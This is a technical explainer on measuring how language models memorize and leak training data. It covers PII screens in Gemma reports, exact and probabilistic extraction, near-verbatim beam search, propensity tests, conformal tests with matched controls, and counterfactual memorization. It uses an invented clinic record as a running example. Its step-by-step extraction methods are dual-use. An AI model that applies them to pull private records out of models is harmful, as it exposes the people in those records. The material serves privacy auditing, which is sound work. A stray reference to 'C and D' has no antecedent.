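Google's developers have screened outputs for personal data only after classifying them as memorized. The latest Gemma report with such a screen appears to be the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering certain personal information out of the training data but gives no results for memorized outputs.

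For Gemma 3, the developers sampled passages from across the training data, prompted the models with 50 tokens from each, and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original text. They called an output exactly memorized if every token matched, and approximately memorized if it was within five edits of the original (an edit distance of 10%). Approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization.

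Gemma 3's developers ran the models' memorized outputs through Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection service, which rates possible personal information as low, medium or high severity. They counted any rating as personal information and found none for any Gemma 3 model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result for Google's larger commercial models. The first *Gemma* paper (2024) reported some personal information in memorized outputs but none at the highest severity. *Gemma 2* (2024) reported lower-severity personal information in 0.00026% of memorized data.

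This screen covers only a small part of what could leak. An output that gives the right phone number but rewords the surrounding sentence may need more than five edits, in which case it doesn't reach the detector. C and D wouldn't reach it either.

The results also depend on which passages are sampled. The clean result for *VaultGemma* came from the same 50-token test. Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated that test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly and nearly 13% within the 10% limit. Sampling evenly across the training data mostly selects text that occurs once, which models rarely memorize. A personal-data screen that starts from such a sample will probably miss an email that someone has forwarded a dozen times.

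Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts such as "Email address of Mark is". In two of the outputs, they found details they could match to real people online, including a council employee's full name and employer. They don't treat this as proof of memorization, since they had no access to the training data. Some matches could be lucky guesses, because the first names are common and the address formats are predictable.

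### What a finding of "no personal data" means

The Gemma 3 developers note that their detector ignores context and raises many false alarms, so they are probably overestimating the amount of personal information. That would be reassuring if the detector had found a little, but it found none, so its only possible errors are details it missed.

False alarms are common. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), only about half of the dates that Presidio flagged as dates of birth actually were, because it flags every date. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio's precision was 25%, partly because it mistook numbers in maths problems for identifiers. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) explains that Presidio and Google's detector treat any match with a known pattern as sensitive, whatever the context. A person can identify these errors by reading the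 flagged text.

Misses are harder to notice because nobody reads the text that a detector passes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared four detectors on 1,773 hand-labelled documents from a collection of scanned business papers. Presidio found 97% of the documents with Social Security numbers, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure tool 70%. Social Security numbers have a fixed format, so they should be among the easiest details to find. The researchers labelled eleven types of sensitive information, including health and marital status, and seven of those types had no detector in any of the four tools.

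Less regular details are much harder to detect. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found only 2% of identifiers that the text gave in part. But in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model missed 22% of people's names in unfamiliar kinds of text, while Presidio found every Social Security number. Specialised tools can do better. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) lists published recall figures from 86% to 99.6%, many of them for medical records.

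A short calculation shows how much these misses matter. Suppose a developer screens n memorized outputs, a share p of them contain personal information, and the detector catches each of those with probability r. If the outputs are independent, the chance that it flags none is

P(no flags) = (1 − rp)ⁿ

If a detector that finds a fraction r of cases flags none of n memorized outputs, the 95% upper limit on p, the true share of outputs containing sensitive details, is about 3/(rn). With 1,000 memorized outputs and a detector that finds 93% of cases, the true share could be as high as 0.3%. If the detector finds only 7%, the limit rises to 4.3%. For a type of detail that the detector doesn't cover, r is 0, and a clean result provides no evidence that the outputs are free of it.

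Detecting more types of detail would help only up to a point. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no list of identifiers can define what is private in ordinary language, because that depends on who is speaking, to whom and about what. For example, "after her divorce" is unremarkable in a newspaper profile but private in a message to a health chatbot. A developer who reports finding no personal data could at least publish how many memorized outputs were screened, which types of detail the detector looked for, and its recall for each type on similar text with known answers.

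## Estimating how often a model will reproduce a record

A model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a clinic scores one output and finds nothing from R, R could still appear in the next output, or in one out of fifty. Before releasing a model, the clinic should estimate how often R would appear. With access to both the model and the records, it can do much of this estimation without generating any text.

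### Discoverable extraction

The usual test for a known training record is *discoverable extraction*. The tester splits the record into an opening and a continuation, gives the model the opening, and lets it continue with greedy decoding. The record counts as extracted if the generated text exactly matches the true continuation.

extraction rate = (records extracted) / (records tested)

Earlier studies used openings of 50 to 500 tokens with 50-token continuations, or 32 tokens for each part, according to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024). R has only about 25 tokens, so the clinic must choose its own split, which determines what leak it tests for. The opening "Maria Keller, 47, asked on 3 March how to" tests whether the model leaks the medicine and the divorce, while an opening that runs as far as "sertraline" tests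 only for the divorce. A sensible opening contains what an attacker could plausibly know already and leaves the secret for the model to supply.

Greedy decoding gives one fixed text per opening, so the test is repeatable and takes little compute, but it also misses leaks. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B in which greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding selected a different one and the text diverged from the original. With the correct token in place, every later token would have been the most probable. When the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens, it produces the whole continuation in 16.2% of attempts. The greedy output was eight token edits away from the original, so a near-verbatim test that allows five edits would also have missed this passage.

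### Probabilistic extraction

*Probabilistic extraction* replaces a yes-or-no result with p, the probability that the model generates the exact continuation in one attempt. This probability is the product of the continuation's token probabilities.

The tester can compute p without generating any text. One run of the model over the whole record, called a *forward pass*, gives the probability of each token in the continuation, and the tester multiplies these together. If the released model will sample only from its 40 most probable tokens, the tester first sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero at each position and rescales the remaining 40 to add up to 1.

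For a 100-token record, the forward pass processes 100 tokens and greedy decoding processes 99. The forward pass is still faster because it processes all positions in parallel, while greedy decoding must finish each token before starting the next.

Suppose the clinic scores R with the opening above, and each word is one token. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next word | Probability | Model's first choice? |
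|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.60 | Yes |
| taking | 0.90 | Yes |
| sertraline | 0.20 | No, another medicine has 0.30 |
| after | 0.50 | Yes |
| her | 0.95 | Yes |
| divorce | 0.70 | Yes |

With greedy decoding, the model names the wrong medicine every time, so R doesn't count as extracted. The product of the six probabilities is 0.036, so sampling would complete R about once in 28 attempts. But Maria Keller's medicine appears within the first three words, which have a combined probability of 0.108, so the model names it in this sentence about once in nine attempts. For a short record, the clinic should score the continuation up to the sensitive word as well as to the end. It also needs matched controls to check whether the model gives "sertraline" the same 0.20 probability after any patient's name.

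### From one attempt to many

An attacker can try more than once. If one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the chance of at least one success to reach P, the attacker needs

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

For the full continuation of R, p = 0.036, so the model needs 19 attempts for a 50% chance of producing it at least once and 82 for a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues checked this formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to models that don't have to write from left to right. For those models, p is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, calculated in the order the model fills them in.

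The extra attempts help more if the attacker can recognise a success. Hayes and colleagues note that someone who extracts a card number can often verify it elsewhere, so one hit among many wrong answers is enough. Nobody can look up Maria Keller's prescription in the same way, so an attacker who sees one medicine in 30% of answers and sertraline, the correct one, in 20% would probably guess wrong. For details that outsiders can't verify, the number of attempts until the first success overstates the danger somewhat, although even a suspicion about someone's medicine can be harmful.

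The researchers set no general limit for n or P, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be too high for personal data. They suggest starting from the number of queries an attacker could make, which a company can restrict with rate limits. A rate limit works only if it is well below 1/p. At p = 0.001, an attacker with 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of extracting the record at least once.

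In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.001. This is a demanding standard for 50 tokens, whose probabilities must have a geometric mean of about 0.87. For the six words of R's continuation, the geometric mean only has to be 0.32, which ordinary predictable text can easily reach. A clinic with short records therefore has to calibrate its own threshold on non-members.

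On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the OLMo 2 models, the change of method mattered a good deal:

| Model | Exact extraction, greedy | Exact extraction, p ≥ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.25% | 0.69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.33% | 1.02% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.61% | 1.61% |

The greedy test found a little over a third of the passages that the probabilistic test found, and the two tests took about the same amount of compute. A developer who already has the model and the records has little reason to report the greedy figure alone.

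### Adding up the near copies

Exact scoring still ignores outputs that differ from the record by a comma. *Near-verbatim extraction risk* is the probability that one attempt gives any text within a chosen edit distance ε of the true continuation:

risk(ε) = sum of p(v) over all continuations v within ε edits of the original

The probabilities can be added because one attempt can produce only one of these texts. With ε = 0, the sum reduces to the exact probability.

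Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Greedy continuation, a near copy | 0.1477 |
| Exact text of the novel | 0.1431 |
| Another near copy | 0.0671 |
| Total | 0.3579 |

A greedy exact test detects no extraction, because the greedy continuation is slightly more probable than the real text. Yet the model reproduces the passage exactly in about one of every seven attempts. Including the two near copies raises the figure to more than one in three, and counting more variants can only raise it further. A wider search for texts within five edits of the passage brought the total probability to at least 0.716, five times the probability of an exact copy.

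There are far too many variants to score them all one by one. The obvious alternative is to generate many continuations and count those that are close enough. For a risk of 1%, the chance that n samples all miss is 0.99ⁿ. To see at least one hit with 95% confidence, the tester needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1

This means 299 samples for each record. For a risk of 0.1%, the number is 2,995.

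One hit shows that the risk exists but is weak evidence of its size. The standard error of an estimated risk p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). A tester needs about 100/p samples to reduce this error to a tenth of p, or 10,000 samples at a risk of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%. In a test on another *Gatsby* passage, where the risk was about 1%, the 95% confidence interval after 30 samples ran from zero to more than 10%.

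### Searching for the probable copies

Most variants have a negligible probability. A model that has memorized a passage is very unlikely to put "jazz" where the text has "the". Cooper and colleagues therefore search only among the continuations the model favours, with a method they call *decoding-constrained beam search*. A beam is a short list of partial continuations that the program extends in parallel. With a beam of 20, a model that samples from its top 40 tokens, and a 50-token continuation, the search works as follows:

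1. Run the model on the opening. Keep the 40 most probable next tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and put the best 20 in the beam.
2. Extend each of the 20 partial texts with its own 40 most probable next tokens. This gives 800 candidates. Multiply each partial text's probability by that of the new token.
3. Drop any candidate that ends too early, and keep the 20 most probable of the rest.
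4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the texts are one token short of full length. Extend them once more, but this time keep all 800.
5. Compute the edit distance between each of the 800 texts and the true continuation. Discard those with more than five edits and add up the probabilities of the others.

The sum is a lower bound on the risk because it adds the exact probabilities of distinct outputs, and any near copies that the search dropped could only increase it. It is also the same on every run, unlike an estimate from random samples.

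The search processes 50 tokens for the opening and 20 for each of the next 49 steps, or 1,030 in total. Generating 20 random samples processes the same number of tokens but has only an 18% chance of producing a hit when the risk is 1%. Detecting a risk of 0.1% would take 3,000 samples, or about 147,000 token evaluations.

A beam of 20 can be wide enough to find probable texts, because most of their tokens must be the model's first choice. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, because 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001. The other 41 or more each have a probability above 0.5, so they must be the model's first choice. A continuation always stays in the beam if its running probability stays above 1/21. To push it out, 20 others would have to be at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more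 than 100%. Less probable copies can drop out, so a bound of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

The researchers also tested a version that drops a partial text as soon as it can no longer end within five edits of the original. This frees space in the beam for better candidates. In their experiments it generally gave a higher bound, though this isn't guaranteed. The search stops when no candidates are left. If that happens after three steps, the search takes about as much computation as generating one greedy output, which would make it practical for a clinic to screen many records that the model hasn't memorized.

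### What exact scoring leaves out

For OLMo 2 32B, the basic search found that 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages had a near-verbatim risk of at least 0.001, compared with 1.42% when it counted only exact copies. The 1.42% figure is slightly too low because the search missed 19 passages that the forward pass had found. Including near copies therefore raises the rate by about 60% from the forward pass's 1.61%, rather than by the 81% calculated from the search results alone.

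The increase was much larger for Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, where 1,606 passages passed the 0.001 threshold only when near copies counted. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because at some point the correct token wasn't among the model's top 40. Yet the average near-verbatim risk of the 1,606 passages was 8.6%, and the highest was 86%. A clinic therefore can't save money by computing exact probabilities first and searching for near copies only where these are high.

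Multiplying an exact rate by a standard factor also cannot correct it. Cooper and colleagues calculated what share of each passage's near-verbatim risk came from the exact text. As model size increased, this share fell for Llama 2 models on *Gatsby* but rose sharply for Pythia models on the Enron emails, which are closer to private records. The researchers leave the cause open, though multiple editions of the novel in the training data might explain part of the difference.

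### What models reproduce without an attack

All these tests give the model the beginning of a training record, so they measure its *capability*, meaning what someone can get out of it by trying. Most users don't prompt a model with part of someone else's record. A model's *propensity* is how often it reproduces training text in ordinary use. Barmina and colleagues built a framework called PropMe to compare capability and propensity.

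The tests covered three models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training on a mixture of two thirds Danish text, from a corpus called Dynaword, and one third Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, which is mostly web pages. DFM Decoder was tested against both of its corpora, which makes four pairs of model and corpus.

Each pair went through five settings:

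- no prompt at all
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence written by volunteers for the Tatoeba collection
- a sentence from a source the model hadn't trained on, chosen to resemble its training data
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

For Dolma 3, the researchers removed 826 of the 2,000 everyday English test sentences because their check found those sentences already in the training data. They then collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens per setting and used SimpleTrace to search the full corpus for matches.

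For any measure f between 0 and 1, the propensity metric is

PM = f(ordinary) / (f(ordinary) + f(attack))

Here f(attack) is the result with training openings and f(ordinary) is the result in one of the other settings. PM is 0.5 if both are equal, and above 0.5 if the model reproduces more without an attack. The table gives near-verbatim recall as a share of each output's words, averaged over the documents that SimpleTrace retrieved:

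| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Training opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 3.53% | 3.38% | 0.23% | 0.34% | 2.91% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.72% | 2.86% | 0.61% | 0.29% | 2.60% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 4.75% | 2.73% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 4.60% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 2.49% | 1.21% | 0.21% | 0.12% | 0.85% |

As expected, training openings produced more copying than natural sentences of both kinds, 4 to 57 times as much, so PM for natural sentences was between 0.017 and 0.201. More surprisingly, generation with no prompt produced at least as much copying as training openings in three of the four pairs. For Comma, PM was 3.53 / (3.53 + 2.91) = 0.548. Once the researchers allowed for sampling error, only OLMo 3's PM, 0.744, was clearly above 0.5, so it's safer to say that the other two of these three pairs showed no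 difference.

The fourth pair is an exception mainly because of language. Without a prompt, DFM Decoder mostly writes Danish, and 11% of these outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from Dynaword, compared with 1.9% from Common Pile. Using a single English word as a prompt brought copying from Common Pile back to the level of the attack.

Most of the unprompted copying was boilerplate, and 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code. Excluding the code-like outputs reduced the share with a run of at least 50 copied tokens from 41.4% to 8.7%, still above the 6.3% for outputs prompted with training openings. For Comma, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long run whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% of outputs prompted with training openings. A clinic therefore can't assume that an unprompted model will reproduce only text that appears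 many times in its training data.

In the attack results, only 1.0 to 2.2% of outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document that supplied the opening, so most long matches came from other documents. If the clinic prompts its model with the beginning of R and compares the output only with the rest of R, it could overlook an exact copy of Anna Novak's record. Extraction probabilities have the same limitation, because each is calculated for one chosen continuation.

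PM compares two settings but doesn't measure how much a model leaks. A model that copies 0.2% in ordinary use and 0.4% under attack has the same PM as one that copies 20% and 40%. PM is also unstable when these rates are small. If the 0.2% rises to 0.3%, PM goes from 0.33 to 0.43. Barmina and colleagues therefore report both rates next to every score. They also caution that their prompts aren't a sample of real use, and that all three models were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Prompts that name a topic or a person without quoting the text fall between their settings and remain untested. For a clinic, "What did Maria Keller ask about?" is an important prompt of this kind.

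### Matching the test to the release

The right setting depends on who will be able to prompt the model and how often.

| What the clinic releases | Prompts to test | Main figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights for download | Openings of the private records, with several splits | Highest near-verbatim risk for each record |
| A public chatbot | Record openings, questions about named people, typical user questions | Chance of a leak within the query limit |
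| A tool for its own staff | A sample of real staff requests | Leaks per 1,000 requests |
| Synthetic text only | The exact prompts used to generate the text | Expected number of leaked records in the release |

Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the prompts, change the sampling settings and try as often as they like, so a low propensity doesn't make releasing the weights safe. For a chatbot, the clinic should estimate the risk using the service's own sampling settings, since a risk computed for the top 40 tokens doesn't apply to a service that samples differently. Propensity matters most for the staff tool, provided that the staff are the only users and have no reason to attack it.

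The attack rate matters little for synthetic text, but even a small probability adds up over a large release. If each generated entry has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reproducing R, a release of 200,000 entries will contain two copies on average and has an 86% chance of containing at least one. The clinic can search the finished text before publishing it, which is more reliable than any estimate. The estimate still helps the clinic plan for how many copies it will probably have to remove.

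### Stating the denominator

The same test results can be reported as very different percentages. Suppose a clinic prompts its model with the openings of 1,000 records, ten times each. The model completes R in two of its ten attempts and never completes any other record. The clinic could truthfully report a 20% risk for Maria Keller, an extraction rate of 0.1% of records, or an expected leak rate of 0.02% of outputs, which sounds the most reassuring but is the least useful to her.

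When the prompts in PropMe were everyday sentences, 0.4 to 0.9% of outputs contained a long copied run, but 3.3 to 7.2% of prompts produced one in at least one of their ten outputs. When the prompts were openings from the training data, the rates were 9.0 to 13.6% of outputs and 21.1 to 35.9% of prompts.

The choice of records matters just as much. Comma reproduced the true continuation in 0.9% of outputs when the test passage occurred only once in its training data, and in 48.5% when the passage occurred at least ten times, though the second group had only 26 prompts. Sampling records uniformly mostly selects those that occur only once, so a clinic should report the rate for repeated records separately, and test all of them if there are few enough.

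Passages can also overlap. Cooper and colleagues cut *The Great Gatsby* into 100-token sequences that start every 20 characters, which gives 13,390 sequences for a short novel. Llama 2 70B passed the near-verbatim threshold on 4,324 of them, or 32%. Because the sequences overlap, one well-known paragraph can account for dozens of them. Repeated outputs from a single prompt are also correlated. When Comma reproduced a true continuation at least once, it did so in 6.9 of the ten outputs on average, so 10,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts provide much less information than 10,000 separate tests. Barmina and colleagues account for this by keeping each prompt's ten outputs together when they calculate confidence intervals.

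A clinic's report could read: "We tested all 40 records that occur more than once and 960 others chosen at random. We prompted the model with the start of each record, stopping before the medicine, used top-40 sampling, and allowed one changed word. Twelve records had a risk of at least 1 in 1,000 of being reproduced per attempt. The highest risk was 20%." Readers can use this to work out the risk over 100 or 10,000 attempts, and someone with a different model can repeat the test.

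## Telling leakage from coincidence with matched controls

Suppose the clinic's chatbot writes "how to stop taking sertraline after her divorce", eight words that also occur in R. Training on R could have caused the match, but so could other things. The phrases are common, and a model that has learned how people write about medicines could combine them without training on R. Maria Keller may have posted her question on a public forum, where the model picked it up before the clinic fine-tuned it. The user may have typed most of the words into the prompt. Or the first few words may make the rest predictable, as "Monday, Tuesday" makes "Wednesday" predictable.

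A prompt can also give away the answer less obviously. Some researchers count a text as memorized if a shorter prompt makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta. A computer search found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token saying by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model had probably trained on. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. The second prompt looked like gibberish but contained several of Brunson's words.

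The Brunson remark is a control. If a method succeeds on text the model can't have trained on, its success on training text is weak evidence of memorization.

### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test, called a *conformal test*, that limits how often a non-member is wrongly flagged. For R, it works as follows:

1. Before looking at any scores, fix the prompt, the decoding rule, the score and the acceptable false-positive rate, α.
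2. Collect N matched controls. For R, these could be other patients' questions to the same chatbot that the clinic kept out of training.
3. Score every control. The score can be the probability that the model completes the record from its opening.
4. Score R in exactly the same way and compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as R) / (N + 1)

5. Claim that the model has memorized R only if p is at most α.

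Suppose the clinic has 199 controls. The model completes R with a probability of 0.036, and the four highest control scores are 0.210, 0.090, 0.041 and 0.022. Three controls score at least as high as R, so p = (1 + 3)/200 = 0.02. The clinic can claim that the model has memorized R at α = 5%, but not at α = 1%.

We can also write this rule as a threshold. Let K be α × (N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the K-th highest control score, which R must strictly exceed. At α = 1%, K is 2 and the threshold is 0.090. At α = 5%, K is 10, so R only has to exceed the tenth-highest control score.

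If R were a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, whatever the distribution of the scores. Its chance of landing in the top ten would be 10/200, or 5%. By the same reasoning, N controls can't support a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1), so a clinic that wants 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

### What the controls must have in common with the record

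The argument about ranks requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that if R were a non-member, only chance would determine its place among the controls. The controls must therefore come from the same source as R and have the same format and a similar length.

Records that arrive after training are convenient controls, but they may mention a new medicine or come from a redesigned form. If that makes them harder to predict than R, the threshold will be too low and the clinic will flag too many records. If a control instead repeats training text, for example because a patient sent the same question twice, the model will give it a high score. That raises the threshold, and the clinic will miss real memorization.

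Changing the name in R to "Anna Novak" doesn't produce a proper control either. The altered text is so close to R that it could count as a member under Cooper and colleagues' definition. But it can still help show whether the model links the medicine to Maria Keller's name.

A low p-value doesn't identify which copy of a text the model learned from. If Maria Keller's question was also on a public forum, R could pass the test even if the clinic's copy had no effect. The clinic can check this by scoring R with the model as it was before fine-tuning.

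The false-positive rate is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target rate of 0.1%, the true rate is between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets.

Testing many records produces more false positives. If the clinic tests 1,000 records at α = 5% and the model has memorized none of them, about 50 will be flagged by chance. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls, the clinic can test at most 250 records while keeping the chance of even one false claim below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false claims among the flagged records. To keep that share below 5%, the clinic sorts the p-values of its J records from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most 0.05 × r/J, and flags the first r records.

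### Calibrated memorization on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia training passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and on 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced exactly, greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
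| False-positive floor, greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at α = 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization at α = 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

In the first two rows, the short test finds 5.70% of members after subtracting the floor, compared with 0.70% for the long one, but its false-positive rate is 46 times as high. Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so the researchers can't adjust the tests to equalise their false-positive rates and compare them fairly.

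They can with extraction probabilities, because these vary continuously. The *calibrated memorization rate* is

M = (share of members above the threshold) − (false-positive rate)

At the same false-positive rate of about 0.1%, 50-token continuations reveal two and a half times as much memorization as 10-token ones. Many 10-token continuations are so predictable that a member has to reach a probability of 0.95 to stand out from the controls, while a probability of about one in 100,000 is enough for 50 tokens.

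In tests of short secrets, coincidence can look like leakage. When asked for only one more token, the model got it right for 65% of members and 58% of controls. A single word such as "sertraline" can be good evidence of memorization only if the model rarely produces the right word for controls.

A manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls chosen by date still contained text from before the cutoff, including the only control the model had reproduced for 50 tokens. Removing those 12 raised the calibrated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where a member must beat every control.

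### Memorized text that nobody could extract

The researchers used a different method for whole books. They cut *The Da Vinci Code* into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation, and computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce each continuation from its opening. The control was *The Secret of Secrets*, a novel by the same author published in 2025, after the model's training cutoff. After removing quotations from older sources, they took the highest probability among the control's remaining windows and rounded it up to the next power of ten, which gave a threshold of 10⁻²¹.

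The windows above that threshold cover the 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* that counts as memorized. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The extractable 12.3% consists of passages with a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Allowing up to five token edits raises that share to 18.7%. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text *extractably memorized* only if it passes the comparison with controls and a realistic number of queries would produce it.

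This method doesn't give a false-positive rate, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and aren't independent controls. The threshold also depends on one passage in one book. Still, 55.6% of the book remains above the threshold when it is raised 100,000-fold, so most of the result doesn't depend on its exact value. Only one window passed for Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, even though that book was also in the training data.

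The number of attempts also depends on what the attacker can access. Decoding-constrained beam search, which needs the model's token probabilities, recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Some of those passages, covering 1.8% of the book, would probably not have appeared in 100,000 samples.

A short record like R can have the opposite problem. The model would complete it about once in 28 attempts, but the clinic couldn't claim at α = 1% that this was memorization.

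### Can models complete text they never saw?

Two papers from 2025, one led by Ken Ziyu Liu and the other by John Morris, argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models can complete real text word for word without having explicitly trained on it. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training text from the text it treated as absent from the training data. A model that completes a line from the US Constitution may well have been trained on many slightly different versions of that line. They add that the failure of one extraction method is little evidence against another method that has been calibrated with controls.

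The reply about near-duplicates is convincing for famous passages, but it depends on how similar a near-duplicate has to be. Cooper and colleagues' near-verbatim tests allow five edits in 50 tokens. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* describes small models trained on much looser variants, which shared only 20% of their tokens with a target sentence. If a model can reconstruct a sentence from many such variants, removing close copies from the controls won't settle the dispute.

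That experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers trained models on mixtures ranging from 180 variants and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no variants. Deleting the exact copies mattered less in mixtures with more variants, but those mixtures also had fewer exact copies to delete.

For the clinic, the dispute is mostly about the remedy. If the model learned Maria Keller's question from three replies that quote it, deleting R alone won't help.

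### Training with and without the record

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turn the direct test, training with and without a text, into a score. They define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy is the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. If models trained with R predict 80% of its tokens correctly and models trained without R predict 55%, mem(R) is 0.25.

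Training one pair of models whose data differ only in R wouldn't be enough, because random variation between training runs would hide the effect. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document.

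In a collection of news articles, unusual text such as passages in capital letters, tables and mixtures of languages scored highest, at around 0.6. A report about a student's suspension from school scored 0.28. Posts about stock options that reused one template scored about 0.04, because a model could learn the template from other posts.

This treatment of repeated text is a drawback for privacy. Among articles with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). If a dozen emails quote R, leaving out one of them changes little, so R gets a low score even if the model can recite it. The clinic would have to leave out all the copies together, and preferably everything Maria Keller wrote.

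The same models can also measure *counterfactual influence*, how much training on one text improves predictions of another. This could in principle show whether training on R made C more likely, even though C shares almost no words with R. But the strongest influences that Zhang and colleagues found were between nearly identical articles. They suspect that models larger than theirs, which had about 112 million parameters, would show influence between texts that share only their meaning. Their models also went through the training data 60 times, far more than is usual in pre-training, and this repetition increases memorization.

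### A cheaper estimate from one model

The prior-aware metric avoids retraining. It compares how likely a continuation s is after its own opening p with how likely it is after other openings:

ratio = P(s | p) / average of P(s | q) over random openings q from the training data

A sequence counts as memorized if P(s | p) is above one threshold and the ratio is above another. Suppose the probability that the model writes "stop taking sertraline" after R's opening is 0.108. If the phrase's average probability after other openings is 0.05, the ratio is only about 2, and the phrase is common in the clinic's records. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 1,080, and something in R's opening makes the phrase much more likely.

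Using small GPT-2 models, the researchers found a correlation of 0.71 between the ratio and counterfactual memorization across 50 sequences. They also applied the metric to the Llama and OPT families of open models, averaging over 5,000 random openings. With the largest models, 55 to 90% of the sequences that a plain probability threshold would classify as memorized failed the second condition. The share was highest for four-token names of people, places and organisations. Even in a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the Pile, about 40% failed.

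These figures are a good reason to distrust plain probability thresholds for short names, but they are less reliable as estimates of how much of the apparent memorization is real. The threshold for the ratio is the average ratio for a set of easily predicted continuations, so it doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The paper describes the metric as a way to rank sequences rather than a calibrated replacement for counterfactual memorization, and tests it only on base models.

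The ratio can also be high without memorization. "Thursday" is very likely after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" and unlikely after a random opening, so its ratio is high even though any competent model can continue the list. Similarly, "stop taking sertraline" fits after "how to" and almost nowhere else. The clinic should therefore average over other patients' openings that also end in "how to", which brings the metric closer to a test with matched controls.

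### Holding back private records

All these methods need access to the model. A clinic that wants to check a set of finished outputs can instead prepare the controls before training. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes this for synthetic tables, and the same steps work for text:

1. Randomly divide the private records into two sets of equal size.
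2. Train the model on one set and hold back the other.
3. Generate the outputs, using prompts that don't favour either set.
4. For each output, find the nearest training record and the nearest held-back record, using the same distance measure for both.
5. Count how many outputs are nearer to a training record, and split ties equally.

If the model learned only what the training and held-out sets have in common, the share of outputs nearest to a training record should be close to 50%. The sets must be the same size because a larger set offers more chances of a close match. If 90% of the records were in the training set, about 90% of outputs would be nearest to a training record even without memorization. A clinic that can hold out only a tenth of its records can compare them with random training samples of the same size, though each sample will miss leaks from the rest of the training set.

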